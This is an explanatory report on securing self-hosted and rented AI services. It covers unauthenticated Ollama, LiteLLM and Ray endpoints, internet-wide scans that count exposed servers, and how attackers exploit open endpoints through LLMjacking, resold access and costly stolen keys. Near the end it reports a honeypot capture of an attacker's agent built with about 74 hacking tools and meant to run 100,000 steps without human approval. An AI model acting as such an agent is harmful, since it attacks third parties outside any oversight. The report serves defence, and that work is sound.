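# Securing deployed AI systems: authentication, privileges and patching

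## The parts of an AI service and how access to them is controlled

An AI service consists of a trained model, a program that runs it, other programs that pass requests to it, and often some that use its output to look up documents or change records elsewhere. Many organisations rent models from providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many also run their own by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training), and installing it on a machine they control. Securing such a service is mostly ordinary computer security. Somebody has to decide who may connect, what each program may access and who installs fixes for flaws. Much AI software leaves those decisions to whoever installs it, and nobody can correct the model's own faults by editing a line of code.

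### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks a company's internal assistant which customer contracts end this quarter. The browser sends the question to the application, the program behind the chat window. The application stores user accounts and past conversations. Its users are normally people, who log in.

Before the question goes to a model, the application usually searches a document index, a database of the company's documents cut into short passages. Each passage is stored with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, and the application adds them to the request. Because the index stores the passages themselves, it holds readable copies of internal text. Normally, only the application and the job that loads new documents need to call it.

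The application sends the assembled request to an AI gateway such as LiteLLM, a program that sits between applications and several model providers. The gateway stores the company's API keys, the secret strings a provider uses to identify which account to bill. It normally receives requests from the company's own applications and forwards each one either to a commercial provider or to the company's own inference server, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. Ollama and vLLM are common inference servers.

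The inference server stores the model's weights and accepts requests at a network address called the model endpoint. If there is a gateway, only the gateway should send requests to the server. The endpoint usually offers more than text generation. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, collected 158 operations from the official documentation of 15 frameworks for running models. Only 23 of them generate text or chat. Another 28 load, list, inspect or delete models, 19 upload, download or delete files, and 16 manage notebook sessions and computing clusters.

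The model returns text. If the application's request described tools, that text may contain a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The application reads the call and passes it to a tool server, a program that acts on other systems. The model makes no connections itself. Applications often send tool calls using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for them. The tool server holds the passwords for the systems it acts on, such as the contracts database. It returns the result to the application, which adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool call. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

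Zenity Labs, a research group that ran decoy AI servers in 2026, points out that model endpoints of this kind keep no memory between calls, so the client resends its instructions, the conversation and the tool definitions every time. If a question takes three tool calls, one after another, the client sends four requests through the gateway. The last request also includes everything the tools returned, so anyone who can read the gateway's traffic can read those results along with everything else the client sends.

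### Basic security terms

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request. Authorisation means deciding what that caller may do. The gateway authenticates a request by checking that it carries a valid key, and authorises it by checking which models the key may use. A key might allow the cheap model but not the expensive one. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. For example, an assistant that answers questions about contracts needs only to read one table, so its database account should not be able to delete tables.

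A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw, and it protects a machine only once somebody installs it there. A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

A flaw in Ray, a framework for running programs across many machines, shows how the score works. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, Ray's dashboard up to version 2.53.0 accepted deletion requests without authentication, so that a malicious web page or a machine on the same network could shut down a running service. Version 2.54.0 fixes this. The scorers judged that the attack works over a network and needs no account and no action by a user, but is hard to carry out. It exposes no data, alters a little and can stop the service entirely. CVSS version 3.1 turns each judgement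 into a number:

- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − 1 × 0.78 × 0.44) = 4.22

The sum, 6.44, rounds up to 6.5, which counts as medium. The factor 0.44 is the value for a difficult attack. For an easy attack it would be 0.77, and the same flaw would score 8.2, which counts as high.

The base score rates the flaw itself, so it is the same whether a firm's dashboard is on the internet or closed to outsiders. It also does not show whether anyone is using the flaw. For that, defenders consult the KEV catalogue, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. A medium-severity flaw in the catalogue often deserves attention before a critical one outside it, though a flaw missing from the catalogue is not necessarily safe.

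CVEs mostly cover mistakes in code, so there is usually no CVE for a server that its owner put online without a password. But a CVE can also cover a default setting. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* describes one assigned because Ray 2.52.0 left authentication off unless the operator turned it on, which Ray's developers had long treated as part of the design.

### Listening locally and listening everywhere

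A program that accepts connections listens at an address and a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the same machine. Every computer has a loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which only programs on that computer can reach. It normally has at least one other address, on an office network or the internet. A server listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every address the machine has. The routers and firewalls in between then determine whether the whole internet can connect.

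Listening only on the local address blocks direct connections from other machines. Other users and programs on the same computer can still connect, and another program can forward outside requests to the local port. Ollama's documentation includes a sample configuration for the web server Nginx that forwards requests for a public domain name this way, and one-line commands that do much the same through the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. None of these samples includes a check on the caller. An administrator who looks only at Ollama's own setting will see 127.0.0.1 and may wrongly conclude that nobody outside can connect.

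According to Ollama's documentation, an ordinary install binds the server to the loopback address 127.0.0.1, port 11434, until somebody changes the setting OLLAMA_HOST. This supports the account in *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, which describes Ollama as listening on loopback by default. Hou and colleagues write instead that it exposes its interface publicly by default.

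Ollama's container image behaves differently from the ordinary install. A container packages a program with everything it needs and runs it apart from the rest of the machine. Docker is the most widely used tool for this. Nobody outside the machine can reach a program in a Docker container until the operator publishes one of its ports. Ollama's *Docker* page gives a command that does this with the option `-p 11434:11434`, which names no address on the host machine. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that Docker then publishes the port on all the host's addresses, which the page calls "insecure by default". *Probllama*, a 2024 report by the security company Wiz on an Ollama flaw, also says that the default Linux installation listens locally while container deployments are open to the network. Hou and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the container as most people start it,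 but not for the ordinary install.

The longer option `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` fixes this by keeping the port on the host's loopback address. Docker releases before 28.0.0 also need an update, because in those versions machines on the same local network segment could still reach such a port.

### The trusted-network assumption

Neither form of Ollama checks who is sending it requests. Ollama states that its local API requires no authentication. The company issues API keys for its cloud service at ollama.com, but creating one does not restrict access to a server at home or in the office.

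Hammouchi and Lenzini treat this as a pattern across AI serving software: developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. They slightly overstate the case when they call listening on all network addresses Ollama's recommended setup for multiple users. Ollama's documentation uses 0.0.0.0 as the sample value when explaining how to change the address, but doesn't recommend it. There is also no warning next to the sample. LiteLLM is more open by default. According to Zenity Labs, it listens on every address at port 4000 and accepts any value as a key unless the operator has set a master key.

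An operator can control access to a model server through the platform that hosts it. Google Cloud's *Run LLM inference on GPUs with Gemma 4 and Ollama* sets Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0, which makes it accept connections on every network interface. That would be a concern on its own, but the same command configures the hosting platform to refuse unauthenticated callers before they reach Ollama.

The risk is higher with Ray, because its purpose is to run code that other people submit. Ray's *Security* states that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", the group of machines Ray manages. Anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard, job service or client can run any code there. Ray does not distinguish a training experiment from the installation of an intruder's software, and it has no access controls to separate one developer from another.

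Ray's developers are now dropping part of the assumption. According to Ray's documentation, operators have been able to require a token (a shared secret) since version 2.52.0. Version 2.59 requires one by default for local clusters, but an operator who manually starts a head node (the machine that coordinates a cluster) without a token gets a warning and the cluster is still open. From version 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, starting a head node this way fails unless the operator has created a token or explicitly opted out. The change will take time to reach running systems. The download statistics on pepy.tech's *ray* page date version 2.59.0 to 2 October 2026 and show that an older release, 2.56.1, was the most downloaded that quarter, with 14% of downloads.

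Ray's token also shows why authentication and authorisation are separate. Every user and machine in a cluster presents the same token, which never expires. Ray can reject requests that lack the token, but it cannot distinguish between those who hold it, so it cannot give them different rights. Its developers still advise operators to isolate the network.

### An example firm

Take an invented firm that has built an assistant for its staff. It rents one Linux server with a public internet address, and no firewall stands in front of it. Four programs run there beside the chat application:

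| Part | What it holds | Who should call it | How the firm set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server (Ollama in a container) | An open-weight model | The gateway | Started with the documented command, so port 11434 is open on every address |
| AI gateway (LiteLLM) | Keys for three commercial providers | The chat application | Port 4000 open on every address, no master key |
| Document index | Passages from contracts, personnel files and manuals | The chat application | One account for all uses, which can read everything |
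| Tool server (MCP) | The password to the customer database | The chat application | Accepts any caller; its database account can read, change and delete every table |

The first weakness is missing authentication on the inference server, the gateway and the tool server. The second is excessive privilege, which is most obvious in the tool server's database account but also affects the index. The third, which the table doesn't show, is that nobody is responsible for updating the software. The staff member who set up the service first tried Ollama on a laptop, where the macOS and Windows versions download updates automatically. On Linux, somebody has to rerun the install script or, for a container, fetch a new image and restart the container, and nobody has done either since the first day.

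Each weakness would be manageable in a firm that had dealt with the other two. CVE-2024-37032, the flaw in Wiz's report, shows how they combine. It let an attacker take over an Ollama server by sending it specially written web requests. On an ordinary Linux install, other machines could not send the server those requests. In the container, as Wiz describes it, the server listened on all addresses and ran as root, the account with full administrative rights. A stranger could therefore send the requests and gain root's powers inside the container. A patch existed, but in June 2024 many servers on the internet were still running versions without it.

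Without authentication, anyone who can reach the firm's systems might exploit an unpatched flaw, not just employees. Anyone who connects to the tool server also gains its privileges, since a stranger can call it directly without going through the model. Missing authentication also hinders least privilege, because a program that cannot distinguish between its callers has to give them all the same rights.

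Because the firm's database account has broad privileges, an intruder who reaches the open tool server can delete the customer records. If the account were limited to reading the contracts table, the break-in would expose only contracts.

The lack of updates makes the other problems harder to fix. A login check is a program and can have flaws that let callers bypass it. An old version may not contain the check at all. Ray releases earlier than 2.52.0, for example, have no built-in authentication, so a firm running one has to update before it can require a token. Closing the ports to the internet would be the quickest improvement for the example firm, but every employee, and anyone who takes over an employee's laptop, could still empty the customer database.

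## Finding AI services that are reachable from the internet

The example firm cannot close a port that nobody there knows is open. The employee who set up the assistant may have forgotten the gateway, and somebody in another department may have put a second model online. The firm therefore needs an inventory of the AI services it runs, who can reach each one and who is responsible for it. Security companies and researchers make similar lists for the whole internet. Their counts of exposed AI services, meaning those that anyone on the internet can reach, range from about 12,000 to more than 300,000, partly because they count different things. An exposed service may still require a password, and it may have no known flaw.

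### Taking the inventory

The first step is to list everything that could have a public address: the firm's address ranges, rented servers, cloud accounts and domain names. The example firm has one server and a few domain names to list. Large companies find this step much harder. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), who work for the internet-scanning company Censys, describe customers with dozens of cloud providers, thousands of cloud projects and hundreds of thousands of internet-facing assets. The company scans the internet continuously and sells the results.

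A list of targets to scan for AI services needs both IP addresses and domain names. Most web services respond only to requests that include their domain name, so a scan of IP addresses alone misses them. A scan of domain names alone would also miss many services, because more than 210,000 of the 320,102 AI services that Hou and colleagues found in April 2025 had no valid domain name.

Next, an administrator checks which programs on each machine accept connections. On Linux, the command `ss -ltnp` lists them with their addresses and ports, and `docker ps` shows the ports that containers publish. An entry with 0.0.0.0 or a public address may be open to the internet. Default ports help to identify AI software:

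| Default port | Program | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 11434 | Ollama | Runs models |
| 8000 | vLLM | Runs models |
| 8080 | llama.cpp | Runs models |
| 8080 | Open WebUI | Chat page for a model |
| 4000 | LiteLLM | AI gateway |
| 7860 | Gradio | Web demonstrations of models |
| 8188 | ComfyUI | Image-generation workflows |

The administrator then reads the firewall rules, both on the machine and in the cloud account. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a report from LeakIX, a search engine for exposed services, recommends allowing only trusted addresses to reach port 11434. On Ubuntu, traffic to a published Docker container port bypasses the rules set with ufw, the system's usual firewall tool. The administrator should also look for web servers and tunnels that forward outside requests to a local port.

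Firewall rules can be out of date, so the firm also scans its own addresses from outside. The scan should come from a connection with no special access, such as a mobile phone's, because the office network may have permissions that strangers lack. A free scanner such as Nmap can try all 65,535 ports on a handful of addresses, which is worthwhile because people often move services away from the default port. Durumeric and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 3% of web services used port 80, the standard web port.

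Searching for the firm's addresses on LeakIX, Censys or a similar search engine is a quick first check, but an empty result does not prove that a server is unreachable from the internet. In September 2024, Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoy servers online to measure how quickly search engines found them. Censys took 12.3 hours on average and Shodan took 76.5 hours. The median for Censys was only 5.7 hours, so a model that someone puts online for a test in the morning could appear in public search results by the evening.

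An open port shows only that something accepts connections. To identify the service, the administrator requests its front page and compares the reply with the list of programs found on the machine. Ollama, for example, replies "Ollama is running". If the outside scan finds a service that nobody found on the machines, the likely cause is a tunnel or a forgotten server.

The administrator then tests whether each service works without credentials by sending it a harmless request from outside, with no key or login session. For Ollama, a request for `/api/tags` returns the names of the installed models and changes nothing. If the names come back, the server is open. Status code 401 or 403 means that the server, or a proxy in front of it, refused the request. A 404 is inconclusive because the path may be wrong. A login page is also inconclusive because it may protect the web interface but leave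 the program's other operations open. With a gateway, the administrator should repeat the request with an invented key, since LiteLLM, for example, accepts any key if it has no master key.

Finally, each service gets a named owner who is responsible for it. The entry also records what the service is for, which data and keys it holds, who may call it and when somebody last checked it. If nobody claims a service, the firm should take it offline after a short warning. Tracing owners is often the slowest step, but it gets problems fixed. In October 2024, Censys found control screens for the water systems of 268 US towns and cities that strangers could operate without logging in. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency then worked with the utilities to take more than 97% of the screens off the internet.

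The example firm's finished list has five entries. Only the chat application and the document index require a login, and none of the five has an owner.

### Services that staff set up on their own

This scan covers only the addresses the firm knows about, and informal services are often reachable at other addresses. An employee may run a model on a home computer and open a port on the home router to use it from work. Another may rent a server with a personal credit card, or use a tunnelling service, which makes a program on an office laptop available at the tunnelling company's address.

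SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers made with Censys, suggests that such cases are common. It placed 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under a different grouping, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%, the same share as the biggest cloud companies. The proportion of home machines is therefore uncertain, and many of them surely belong to hobbyists. But an outsider who finds company documents on one of these hosts may have no way to warn the company. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, describes this problem with industrial equipment on consumer and mobile networks, where public registration records name the carrier instead of the operator.

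Free software also bypasses the purchasing process, where an IT department would normally hear about a new system. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports Censys's view that AI coding assistants make the problem worse because a developer can now set up a service in an afternoon, often with permissive settings. Censys calls the result "shadow AI". In *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026), Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, says companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building AI applications. According to Hou and colleagues, some services are exposed simply because people assume that a program on their own machine is private and overlook that container networking and port forwarding can make it reachable from outside.

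OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own machines, shows how quickly a new product can spread. The first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. According to Pogorelec, Censys found two of these panels exposed to the internet six days later, and 85,478 by 7 April. A firm that had taken its yearly inventory in December would have had no entry for OpenClaw.

A firm has to look beyond its network to find informal services. Cloud bills and expense claims show who is renting servers with graphics processors, the chips that run most models. Network logs show which laptops connect to tunnelling services. Asking staff also works if they don't expect to be punished for answering. The firm should repeat its outside scans, because many of these machines are online only some of the time. SentinelLABS recorded 36% of the Ollama hosts it found only once in 293 days.

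### How scans of the whole internet work

IPv4, the older and more common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,535 ports, for a total of 280 trillion combinations. Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second, so trying every combination once would take four months even if it did nothing else. Instead, it checks about 200 ports on every address each day and 300 ports on the networks of known cloud companies. It scans the remaining ports slowly, taking nine months to complete a round, and uses statistical models to guess where else services are likely to be.

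The scanner first checks whether anything accepts a connection. It then exchanges a few messages with the program it has found and stores the reply. Finally, it compares the reply with fingerprints, which are patterns typical of one product, such as a page title. Censys checks each service again at least daily and deletes the record if the service has not responded for 72 hours.

Durumeric and colleagues describe several ways such data can mislead. A fingerprint may be too broad. Shodan reported 216,000 systems running CODESYS, a program for industrial controllers, because it gave that label to anything on port 2455 whose reply contained the words "operating" and "system". Only about 2,600 were actually running it. Some machines also give nearly identical replies on every port. They are a tiny fraction of all machines, but in a scan of all ports their false services outnumber the genuine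 ones.

Old and duplicate records inflate the totals further. In 2024 FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet services, listed 3.1 billion services. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 65% of its records were unique and 20% were accurate:

3.1 billion × 0.65 × 0.20 = 403 million

By the same method, 730 million of Censys's 794 million records were good. Censys staff were rating their competitors, which is a reason for caution. However, they tested the records with fresh scans of the services, and the engines' accuracy exactly followed the age of their records, as measured by dates the engines themselves supply.

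No scanner finds every service. The team also pooled the active services that five search engines had found. On ports outside the busiest 100, Censys had found 82% of the pooled services, FOFA 43% and Shodan 10%. Researchers who use different search engines can therefore get totals that differ several-fold, even if they make no mistakes.

### Four published counts

| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
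|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA records matching 15 AI programs | 320,102 services, of which 155,423 Ollama |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days of scanning | Hosts where Ollama appeared at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | Early 2026 | Ollama servers open without authentication | 12,269 |
| Censys, as reported by Pogorelec | October 2025 and July 2026 | Addresses with any of 44 AI-related products | 164,088 and 267,915 |

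Hou and colleagues wrote a FOFA search for each program, based on its default port, page title and similar features, and checked some of the results by hand. They then sent requests without credentials to a sample of services for each program. They wanted a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires a sample of 384 services when the population is large (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384).

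The share of services that responded to a request without a password varied widely by program: 309 of 384 for Ollama (80%), 10 of 362 for vLLM (2.8%) and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI (0.5%). If each rate holds for all the services of its kind, about 133,000 of the 320,102 services, less than half, would have responded, and 125,000 of those were Ollama. The researchers left out two programs, with about 8,300 services between them, because their interfaces vary too much to test. The services that did not respond did not necessarily have passwords, since some may have been offline and FOFA may have mislabelled others.

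Hou and colleagues also counted services rather than machines. They found 6,206 services under a single domain name at two addresses, which they attribute to automated hosting with ready-made templates. Two machines giving the same false reply on thousands of ports could also explain the result.

SentinelLABS counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but they were not all online at once. The total also counts some computers more than once, because many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. A computer whose address changes monthly would appear as about ten hosts. The researchers describe a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts.

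Their other figures suggest that roughly 25,000 Ollama servers were reachable on an average day, one-seventh of the headline number. They recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. The estimate assumes that the scanner recorded each reachable host about once a day. That fits the most persistent 13% of hosts, which produced nearly 76% of the observations, or about 240 each.

LeakIX used the strictest definition, counting only Ollama servers where a stranger could list the models and run them. It says these are cloud deployments rather than hobbyists' machines at home. Its data only partly support this, since the four largest hosting networks it names account for 4,097 of the 12,269 servers, or a third.

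### Why the Ollama counts differ tenfold

Most of the gap between SentinelLABS's count of 175,108 servers and LeakIX's 12,269 arises because the SentinelLABS count covers more than one day. Its single-day figure is about 25,000, roughly twice LeakIX's. Different scanner coverage could easily account for the remaining difference, and so could LeakIX's exclusion of servers that require a login.

The estimate of 125,000 from Hou and colleagues' data is harder to explain. Old records cannot be the reason, because these servers responded when the researchers contacted them. Duplicates might be part of the reason. Durumeric and colleagues found that a third of FOFA's records in general were duplicates. If the same were true of the Ollama records, about 80,000 servers would remain, which is still three times the SentinelLABS estimate for a typical day.

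Honeypots, decoy servers like the ones Zenity Labs ran, could account for some of the remainder. A decoy Ollama server responds without a password because it is meant to attract intruders, so testing for a response does not filter it out. Hou and colleagues' method has no step for removing decoys.

One of their results also looks odd for genuine servers. Of the 384 Ollama services in the sample, 289 responded to a request to list their models, but only 9 gave their version number. Ollama requires no login for either request. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had restricted the version request, but it would be strange to do that while letting strangers see and run the models. Decoys that imitate only the most popular operations would produce the same pattern, as would a measurement error.

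Until someone explains this, it is safer to estimate that tens of thousands of Ollama servers are open to strangers at any one time, rather than hundreds of thousands. Censys's figures for July 2026 support the lower estimate. Two other products, n8n and OpenClaw, account for roughly 168,000 of its 267,915 addresses, which leaves about 100,000 for the other 42 products, including Ollama. Censys cannot have found close to 175,000 Ollama servers at once unless a great many of them share an address with n8n or OpenClaw.

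### What the 63% growth figure shows

Censys's 2026 report, published in October, gives the most recent total, and it compares two dates:

(267,915 − 164,088) / 164,088 = 103,827 / 164,088 = 63.3%

Besides models, the total includes gateways, databases for AI search and programs that connect AI to other software. The largest product is n8n, a tool for automating tasks across several applications, with 113,926 addresses, or 43% of the total. Hinton points out that n8n began as a general automation tool and is now marketed for AI. A company may therefore run a product on Censys's list without using it for AI, for example to copy orders into a spreadsheet.

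OpenClaw accounts for much of the growth. Its control panel did not exist in October 2025, and Sabin reports that Censys found more than 54,000 exposed panels in the 2026 data. That is about half of the 103,827 additional addresses. Without OpenClaw, the rise would be about 30%, or somewhat more if some of those machines also run another product on the list. The number of exposed panels fell by more than a third between April, when there were 85,478, and July, which a comparison of October with July does not show.

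Other products grew too. In a preview of the report, Censys (2026) gives nine-month increases of 97% for LiteLLM and 169% for Langflow, a program for assembling AI applications. For the preview, Censys counted about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and over 294,000 in July 2026, across 43 products. Both counts are roughly a tenth higher than those in the final report, even though the final report covers one more product.

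Censys gives no reason for the change to its AI figures. According to a correction in the preview, Censys re-examined the industrial control system hosts in August 2026 and removed some that were probably not real devices. A similar clean-up of the AI data would explain the lower totals, but this is a guess. The final totals are the ones to use. The growth rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%, because the earlier and later counts fell by similar proportions.

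Changes in the scanner can also raise the count. If Censys began recognising some of the 44 products only after October 2025, part of the increase reflects better detection. Durumeric and colleagues mention that Censys scans the relevant ports more often for several weeks after a new vulnerability becomes public, so a disclosure can raise the affected product's count. These effects are unlikely to account for most of the 63% increase, because OpenClaw's panels were certainly new and Censys's count of exposed industrial control systems rose only about 4% in two and a half years.

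The figure is therefore good evidence that AI-related software is now reachable from the internet at many more addresses. It does not measure how many of them lack authentication, because Censys counted products without testing whether each one requires it. Hinton notes Censys's warning that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

The growth also doesn't show that operators have become more careless. That would require knowing the total number of installations, including those behind firewalls, which outside scans can't count. If the total had doubled over the same nine months, the exposed share would have fallen by about 18% (1.63 / 2 ≈ 0.82), even though the number of exposed addresses rose by 63%.

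## Working out what an open model endpoint gives an attacker

In the example firm's inventory, the inference server, the gateway and the tool server all accept requests from strangers. What a stranger gains from the inference server or the gateway depends on which operations that service accepts. Some kinds of misuse need only text generation, while others need model management (loading, copying or deleting models). The most serious kinds need code execution, which means making the machine run a program the attacker chooses.

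| What the attacker gains | What the endpoint must allow | Where the example firm is open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Free computing | Text generation | Ollama and the gateway |
| Access to resell | Text generation from models that buyers want | Mainly the gateway |
| A model to plan other attacks, without an account | Text generation | Ollama and the gateway |
| Other people's prompts and stored data | An application that adds the data, readable logs, or code execution | The gateway, if it logs requests |
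| Copies of models, or control over them | Model management | Ollama |
| A foothold on the host | Code execution, through a flaw or a feature | Any of the programs, since nobody updates them |

### How quickly attackers find an endpoint

Several groups have put decoys online and recorded the requests they received. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a spring 2026 experiment in which a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, as a powerful AI server. The search engine Shodan listed it within three hours, and probes for AI capabilities began an hour later. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that 14 decoys run by the fraud-prevention company Vectoral received their first malicious request within five hours. Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD decoys also received their first probes within hours. Lenhard concludes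 that scanners will find an open server "within minutes", which is faster than any of these measurements.

Most visitors only check what an endpoint offers. InferD ran for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and logged 24,192 requests from 2,342 sources. About 64% of these requests fetched the front page or the list of models, and 71% of the sources sent a single request. Many sources belonged to known scanning services. Vectoral's decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three-quarters of those requests checked what was on offer, and only about 6% of addresses asked a model to generate anything.

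Before using a server, attackers check that a real model is answering. Between February and June 2026, Zenity recorded about 60,000 trivial messages, such as "hi" and "ping", from 235 addresses. Other checks use simple questions, such as the one that gives Stevens (2026) its title, *How many states are there in the United States?* Stevens found this question repeatedly in decoy logs and interpreted it as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. The checks have become harder to fool. Lenhard describes a riddle about sheep in which the numbers changed every time, so that a decoy could not pass with a stored answer.

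An operator who finds such questions in a server's log should assume that the server is already on somebody's list. If the log contains only requests for the front page, the visitor may just have been a search engine.

### Free computing

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model or model account without permission and at the owner's expense. According to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), the security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024 for attackers who ran models with stolen cloud credentials. An attacker doesn't need to steal credentials to use an open endpoint, and can enter its address in an ordinary client program in place of a commercial provider's.

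On the firm's own Ollama server, these requests use electricity and processor time and slow the assistant down for staff. The gateway is worth more to a thief because the commercial providers behind it bill the firm for each request.

Much of the use is mundane. Visitors to the Raspberry Pi tried to use it to interpret a microprocessor's technical documentation, write an erotic novel and sort social media posts about new vulnerabilities. One tried to reach Anthropic's models through it, presumably hoping it was a gateway. About 95% of the prompts captured in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) were for roleplay.

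Visitors to Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy mostly requested Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. This suggests an interest in cheap computing capacity, though the researchers point out that a decoy imitating Ollama attracts tools that look for such models.

### Resale

A thief can also sell the access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain for this, observed through decoys run by Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Bots search the internet for open endpoints. Machines linked to an online marketplace then test them by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. On average, these tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. The marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price,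 advertises on Discord and Telegram, and takes PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Cohen and Fogel report 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days and an average of 972 a day. These figures do not fit together:

- 35,000 / 40 = 875 sessions a day
- 35,000 / 972 = 36 days
- 972 × 40 = 38,880 sessions

Rounding the total cannot explain a gap of nearly 4,000 sessions. The average may leave out four days when the decoys were offline, but this is a guess. "Roughly 900 a day" is a safe summary. Cohen and Fogel also counted several attackers together, so the total does not measure the resale business. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic came from a campaign looking for MCP servers, and they found no confirmed connection between that campaign and the marketplace.

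Data from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, support part of Pillar's account. GreyNoise's Ollama decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. They tried more than 73 model names, which GreyNoise interprets as a search for misconfigured gateways to commercial models. One of the two addresses, with 30,514 sessions, is the one Cohen and Fogel identify as the marketplace's tester, so both companies' decoys recorded its activity.

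The last link is less certain. Cohen and Fogel do not report buying access and seeing their own requests arrive at a decoy, which would have proved that the marketplace resells what its testers find. But other researchers have seen similar trade. Sophos found sellers on criminal forums offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and in 2024 Sysdig found evidence of a reverse proxy, a server that passed customers' requests to hijacked accounts.

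Sellers can profit despite the discounts because they pay almost nothing for the stolen access. This makes theft worthwhile even when the thief earns far less than the victim loses. For example, a seller who resells $10,000 worth of requests at half price earns $5,000, while the account's owner pays the full $10,000.

Buyers also take a risk, because whoever controls the endpoint can read what they send. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone added a decoy to a service offering "free" model backends. A programmer's coding agent then sent the decoy a real working session, with its history, file system output and a list of the tools on the programmer's machine. An employee who uses a suspiciously cheap model service could give away the firm's code in the same way.

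### What a stolen key can cost

Commercial providers charge by the token, here meaning a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. The cost of a stolen key is:

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts are per request. Input tokens usually make up most of the bill when the thief runs an agent, because every request includes the whole conversation so far.

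Suppose a thief takes the firm's Anthropic key from the gateway and uses it with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that it can reuse from a recent request, and gives this as 5% of the standard input price. The standard price is therefore $4 per million. The example assumes $20 per million for output, following Anthropic's usual practice of charging five times the input price. An agent that sends 10,000 requests a day, or seven a minute, with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, would cost:

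10,000 × (20,000 × $4 + 1,000 × $20) / 1,000,000 = 10,000 × $0.10 = $1,000 a day

Input accounts for $800 of this, so the assumed output price makes little difference. Even if output cost $40 per million tokens, the total would rise only to $1,200. Caching matters much more. If the provider reused 90% of the input and charged 1.25 times the standard price to store the rest, the bill would fall to about $340 a day. Some client programs use caching automatically, but a thief who isn't paying has no reason to make sure of it.

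Articles about LLMjacking often cite a much larger figure, $46,000 a day. This is a 2024 estimate by Sysdig, not an actual bill. According to Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024), Sysdig assumed that the attacker used Claude 2.x, a model of that time, and reached the usage limit in several cloud regions. Clark describes the figure as a modelled worst case. At ten cents a request, a thief would need to make 460,000 requests a day, more than five every second, to run up the same bill.

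The account's limits therefore matter more than the headline figure. If the provider caps this key at $200 a day, the thief in the example can spend no more than that. But a thief who reaches the cap also locks the firm's own staff out of the model, a risk of usage limits that Sysdig warned about in 2024.

### Planning attacks on other people

An attacker can use an open model to plan and direct break-ins elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, a decoy run by the security company Symantec captured a request containing the complete instructions for an agent built to do this. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the request defined about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet, exploiting web software, stealing databases and controlling hijacked machines. The agent was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for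 approval.

The endpoint only has to generate text for this to work. Its model chooses the next step and outputs a tool call, and the attacker's program runs it against another victim. If each step took one request of the size in the cost example, a full run through a commercial account would cost $10,000.

Symantec's decoy did not run the tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted to do but not whether they have succeeded elsewhere. The agent was one of many visitors. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were checks on model endpoints, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

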